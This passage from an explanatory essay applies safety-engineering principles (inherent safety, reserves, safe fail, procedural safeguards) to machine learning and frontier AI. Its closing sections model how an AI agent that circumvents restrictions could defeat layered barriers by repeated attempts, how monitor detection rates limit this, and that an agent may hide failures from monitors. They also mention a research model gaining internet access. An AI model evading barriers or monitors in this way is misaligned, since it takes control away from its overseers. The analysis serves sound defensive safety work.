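| *Handbook of Safety Principles*, five parts | broad theme | demonstrability |
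| The five principles of 2014 | effect on the accident sequence | un-graduated response |
| Hansson, 2022 | question the principle answers | error tolerance |

### Do the principles prevent accidents?

These classifications are not evidence that the principles work. The *Handbook* criticizes the literature for relying too much on advocacy and calls for research on whether the principles "make a difference in practice".

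*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) makes the same complaint as the *Handbook*. It describes a field in which theorists fight "with keynotes and editorials" and practitioners use neither theory nor evidence. It contrasts this with medicine before the evidence-based movement, when doctors often failed to use the evidence they had, whereas safety researchers mostly don't have the evidence yet.

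The best evidence so far concerns accidents at work. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions, using searches that ended in July 2015. Only 16 were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated about a third of the 100 studies as high quality. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without the workplace having to decide to use them. Safety training was ineffective without other measures, and the evidence on audits was limited or insufficient.

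This supports the usual preference for technical measures over procedural safeguards. It doesn't show that removing a hazard is better than guarding against it, because the reviewers count both as engineering controls. For example, a machine guard and a harmless substitute for a poison fall into the same category.

Later research has not filled the gap. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a study by RAND Europe, examined 53 reviews published since 2015 and found the evidence sparse and often poor. Some of the research measured only what workers knew about safety, not whether fewer of them got hurt. Twelve of the reviews dealt with education and training but only four with technology and engineering, where Dyreborg and colleagues had found the largest effects.

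Sweden has rebuilt many roads with three lanes and a central rail that prevents head-on collisions, and Hansson cites an estimate that this design cuts deaths by about 80%. But it is unclear which safety principle explains the reduction, because the rail is a safety barrier, it makes one type of crash almost impossible, and the road authority installed it as part of Vision Zero. Researchers can measure the effect of a particular rail or valve, but when principles overlap, they can't attribute that effect to any one of them.

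It is even harder to measure how well a principle prevents rare disasters. Suppose that 400 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year. On average, there would be two meltdowns in 50 years, and a principle that halved the risk would reduce that to one. Nobody could tell such a small difference from luck. Researchers also cannot simply rely on the record of minor accidents, which often have different causes. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had reportedly gone six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers.

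## Applying the principles to AI systems

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, seems to have been the first to apply Möller and Hansson's work to machine learning. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), he adopted their view that safety means reducing uncertainty as well as risk, and proposed a machine learning counterpart for each of their four groups of principles. He and Homa Alemzadeh, an engineer at the University of Virginia, then extended the mapping to surgical robots, self-driving cars and loans. They count an unwanted outcome as a safety problem only if it is severe enough, so a spam filter hiding an important email does not qualify.

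Hansson has also written about AI, but mainly about its ethics. In *Self-Driving Vehicles*, Hansson and Lundgren (2021) warn that pedestrians may step out in front of a driverless car because they trust its brakes. In *Digital Technology in Healthcare*, Hansson and Fröding (2024) stress the need to preserve human contact between patients and staff and to avoid unfair treatment. Other people have mapped the safety principles onto AI in detail.

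### What average error leaves out

Developers usually train a machine learning model by adjusting it until its average error on a set of examples is as low as possible. A loss function scores each prediction against the right answer. With m examples, the quantity to minimise is

(1/m) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ),

where L₁ is the loss on the first example, and so on. If the examples are typical of the cases the model will meet, a low average in training means a low expected loss in use. This deals well with risk, but Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that it neglects uncertainty.

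The examples an AI system learns from may not be typical of the situations it will face. Surgical robots often learn from a few simple tasks performed by expert surgeons, while real operations vary much more. Developers can sometimes correct for such a difference, but only if they know what it is.

Even a typical set of examples includes few rare cases, or none, so the model's answer to a rare case depends on assumptions built into the software rather than on data. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, describe this problem in the oil and gas industry, where companies have plenty of data on normal operation but little on accidents. A model that monitors a plant therefore learns little about the accident conditions in which people most need it.

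Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a model may make only a few predictions, so its long-run average error rate can be a poor guide to how it will do on them. Suppose a diagnostic model errs 1% of the time and a clinic uses it on 20 patients. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and a single error means an error rate of 5% at that clinic. This is risk, because the 18% follows from a known error rate. It becomes uncertainty if nobody knows what kinds of patients the clinic will treat.

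The loss function can also be a poor measure of harm. Unless developers adjust it, a missed tumour may count the same as a false alarm.

### Interpretable models and causal features

As a counterpart to inherently safe design, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose using models that people can interpret and leaving out features (pieces of information a model uses to make predictions) that do not cause the outcome. Both measures should keep a model from relying on accidental patterns in its data.

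One of their examples is a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months. The developers insisted on readable rules, and when they read them, found that a few features reflected contracts that required employees of a company IBM had bought to stay for a fixed period. The pattern fitted the old data but would not hold in future.

Here interpretability helped people find a hazard, but removing the hazard was a separate step. This is more like inspecting a boiler than replacing it with low-pressure heating. Interpretability arguably belongs with the procedural safeguards, since the flaw would have remained if nobody had read the rules.

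Varshney and Alemzadeh partly answer this. They don't count explanations that developers add to an opaque model afterwards, because such an explanation is not the rule the model uses. A developer who accepts only readable models from the start does remove any rule too complicated for a person to check. This reduces uncertainty, although a readable rule can still be wrong.

Leaving out non-causal features fits the category better, since a model cannot use information it never receives. But the developers have to know what causes the outcome, and other features may carry the same information. Varshney and Alemzadeh ran into this problem in a study of loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname strongly indicates religion and caste. Including surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. Dropping them did not guarantee fairness,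 because other features could be correlated with surnames.

Inherent safety is even harder to achieve for the large neural networks that self-driving cars use to recognise objects. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues thought the field was "far from reaching" inherently safe AI, and they concentrated on safe fail and safety margins instead. In the 2025 revision of *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible for now to understand an AI system well enough to rule out faults.

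### Robust objectives as safety reserves

Varshney and Alemzadeh's main counterpart to a safety reserve is a different training goal. Let θ stand for the conditions in which people will use the model, which the developers do not know in advance. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under those conditions, and R\*(θ) is the expected loss of the best possible model for them. The developers then choose the model with the smallest value of

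max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)],

which corresponds to a safety margin, or of

max over θ of [R(h, θ) ÷ R\*(θ)],

which corresponds to a safety factor. In words, they find the conditions in which each model falls furthest short of the best possible result, and pick the model whose worst shortfall is smallest.

Here is an example with invented error rates:

| Conditions | Model A | Model B | Best possible |
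|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Changed | 20% | 6% | 5% |

If changed conditions make up 5% of cases, the average errors are

A: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

B: 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 6% = 3.15%

so A wins on average. But A's worst shortfall is 15 percentage points (20 − 5), while B's is only 2 (3 − 1). The ratio also favours B, though less clearly, because A's error is up to 4 times the best possible and B's is up to 3 times.

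A makes fewer errors on average as long as changed conditions make up less than 12.5% of cases. Developers who know the true share can compare the averages. Those who don't can use the robust method and choose B, accepting two extra errors per hundred normal cases in exchange for protection when conditions change, much as the builders of a stronger bridge pay for extra steel.

The margin and the factor can rank A and B differently. If the best possible error in normal conditions were 0.5% instead of 1%, B's error there would be 6 times the best possible, while A's worst ratio would still be 4. A would then do better on the factor while B still did better on the margin, so developers have to decide which measure matters more.

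Developers also have to list the conditions. Extra steel helps a bridge survive many failures that nobody thought of, but model B is better only in the changed conditions its developers considered. If they included fog and forgot snow, B may do worse than A in snow. The robust objective therefore shares a weakness with PRA, since both depend on a list of what could go wrong.

Mohseni and colleagues use "safety margin" for the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance on the road. Engineers usually want a safety margin to be large because it is a reserve, but this difference measures a weakness and should be as small as possible.

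#### A limit on unfairness

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe another kind of safety factor, which limits how much more a model may harm a protected group, such as a religious minority, than other people. They take the limit from the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline that an employer should hire from one group at no less than 80% of the rate for another.

A minimum ratio makes sense for hiring because being hired is a benefit. Varshney's 2016 paper applied the same minimum of 4/5 to a ratio of harms, so a model that harmed 10% of the protected group and 5% of everyone else would have a ratio of 2 and pass. The later paper corrects this to a maximum of 5/4, which the same model would fail.

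The corrected formula is still flawed because it compares the total harm to each group instead of the harm per person. If the protected group makes up a tenth of the population, its members could suffer about eleven times as much harm per person as everyone else before the ratio reached 5/4. Dividing each total by the size of the group gives the comparison that Varshney and Alemzadeh evidently intended.

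Even then, the ratio is not a safety reserve in the engineering sense, such as a safety factor, which compares a structure's strength with its load. The ratio only compares one group of people with another. A model that wrongly refuses half the applicants in both groups has a perfect ratio of 1, and a developer could improve a bad ratio by making decisions worse for the majority. A limit on unfairness may be well worth having, but a model can meet it and still be dangerous.

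### The reject option

Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest achieving safe fail with the "reject option", in which a model that can't make a reliable prediction reports this and passes the case to a person. Models commonly do this when their confidence is low, but confidence is a poor measure of reliability in unfamiliar cases.

Suppose a model estimates an employee's chance of resigning from the number of years since their last promotion. Nobody in its data has waited longer than 8 years. The model fits the curve

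chance of resigning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 0.5 × years)),

which gives about 5% for someone just promoted, 50% after 6 years and 73% after 8. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion. For that employee, this invented curve gives 99.6%. The model is more confident about this case than about anyone in its data, although it has no evidence about anyone similar. A rule that passes on only the cases near 50% would let the prediction through.

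Where data are plentiful, a model's low confidence usually means that similar people behaved differently, which is a good reason to ask a human to decide. Far from the data, its confidence depends mostly on the shape of the curve the developers chose. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a human always examine rare combinations of features. This is difficult when a model uses hundreds of features, because almost every case is rare in some respect. Other methods estimate a model's uncertainty more directly, but Mohseni and colleagues cite one that needed 128 runs of a steering network for each estimate, which is a lot of computation for a computer in a moving car.

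Passing a case to a person is also not always safe. Ringstad and colleagues criticise approaches to AI risk that rely too heavily on people as the last barrier and assume they can always keep control. An operator who sees only the hardest cases gets little practice on ordinary ones. When a system has to act within milliseconds, there is no time to ask anyone, and Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that only an automatic stop, like a dead man's handle, will work.

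### Audits, warnings and open data

Procedural safeguards carry over to machine learning most easily. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest interfaces that warn people who are about to set up a model badly, and open code and data that outsiders can audit. The data has to be open too because a model's behavior depends on it as much as on the code. They also recommend simulating rare failures of surgical robots, such as faulty sensor readings or wrong commands from a novice. Alemzadeh and other researchers had already studied 14 years of incident reports to the US Food and Drug Administration to learn what had gone wrong with such robots and how surgical teams had responded.

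Openness can conflict with other aims. Medical records are private, and a company may regard its data as its most valuable asset.

### General-purpose models

In a 2016 paper, Varshney divided machine learning into high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, and low-stakes uses, such as choosing the top story on a news site. The low-stakes uses tend to have enormous amounts of data, so they involve less uncertainty, and minimising average error is good enough for them. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, don't fit this pattern. They also learn from enormous amounts of data, but the same model may write a birthday poem for one person and advise another about medication.

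*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024), which draws on Hansson's work, argues that the uncertainty about such models often cannot be meaningfully quantified. Developers can foresee that someone will try to make a model write malicious software, but it is unclear how they could estimate the probability before many people use the model. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) adds that engineers have few concrete safety requirements to test when a model has no definite purpose. *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry* (Lootz, Bergh and Heide, 2025), by staff at Norway's offshore safety regulator, similarly reports more uncertainties about AI than about other technologies.

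The four groups can still help compare the safeguards for these models, although this is an interpretation and the developers do not describe their safeguards this way. Leaving texts about biological weapons out of the training data comes close to inherently safe design, because it reduces the amount of dangerous knowledge in the model that needs guarding. The protection is incomplete if the model can find the missing material with a search tool or work it out from harmless facts.

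Limited ability works in the same way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The independent evaluator METR tended to agree in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), but thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. A chemical plant with a small stock of poison is safe for a similar reason. But AI developers are trying to make their models more capable, so this protection will shrink unless the safeguards improve.

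OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, one of the measures it introduced after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This restriction removes one route to harm but leaves the models as capable as before, so it is closer to a barrier than to inherently safe design.

OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This resembles safe fail, since stopping a training run is usually safe, unlike stopping an aircraft's engines. But someone or something has to notice the problem and give the order, whereas pressure opens a boiler's safety valve directly. If 1,000 AI agents each take one action every five seconds, they take 7,000 actions in 35 seconds and 720,000 in an hour. If it takes an hour to notice a problem, faster detection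 would therefore help far more than a faster halt.

Procedural safeguards include OpenAI's reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, and outside reviews like METR's. Safety reserves are the hardest group to match to AI practice. A developer could stop well before a model becomes able to do something dangerous, but that margin, unlike the load on a bridge, has no agreed unit of measurement.

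### Barriers made of software

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can rule out faults in an AI system, so they want to surround it with guards, simpler systems that check its behaviour and that engineers understand better. But a guard often needs AI too. To stop a self-driving car from hitting a lorry, for example, the guard must first recognise the lorry. If the guard and the car use similar models trained on similar pictures, both may fail to recognise an unusual lorry.

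This is the common-cause problem in a new form. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) explains that nuclear engineers can calculate very low accident probabilities because they assume that barriers based on different physical principles fail independently. She points out that this assumption no longer holds when software replaces physical devices. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail on the same input, whereas a steel wall and a pump have little in common.

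Bloomfield and Rushby propose using different methods at different levels, with conventional, well-tested guards at the bottom. This counts against relying only on a second language model to check a language model's answers. A physically separate network is less likely to share the first model's flaws than a second language model is.

### Hazards that look for gaps

A capable AI agent may look for gaps in a barrier, unlike a hazard such as fire. Engineers usually treat deliberate attacks as a subject separate from safety. Habli classes unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event, and Mohseni and colleagues likewise assign deliberate exploitation of a model's weaknesses to security.

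When an AI agent gets around a restriction to finish its task, any resulting harm is hard to classify as an accident or an attack. The developers did not intend it, and there may be no outside attacker, but the agent can try one method after another, as a burglar would. Safety engineers have some experience with people who defeat safeguards, such as those who tied down the safety valves on early steam engines, but the boilers themselves were passive.

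In a hypothetical system with three independent barriers that each fail 1 time in 100, a fire effectively gets one attempt, so it would pass all three 1 time in 1 million. An agent that can try each barrier repeatedly, with a 1 in 100 chance of success per attempt, and keep its progress would need an average of 100 attempts per barrier, or 300 in all. If nobody notices the failed attempts, it is certain to get through eventually.

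If a monitor detects a fraction d of failed attempts, and the first detection stops the agent for good, its chance of passing one barrier is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × d),

and its chance of passing all three is the cube of that:

| Failed attempts detected | Chance of passing all three barriers |
|---|---|
| None | certain |
| 1% | about 1 in 8 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 50% | about 1 in 130,000 |
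| All | 1 in 1 million |

At a detection rate of 10%, adding a fourth barrier reduces the agent's chance of success to about 1 in 14,000. Raising the detection rate to 50% instead reduces it to about 1 in 130,000. The real chance could be much higher, because an agent may learn from its failures or hide them from the monitor. Observability in depth, which helps the operators of an ordinary plant notice a broken barrier, is therefore even more important when the hazard is an agent that can try again.
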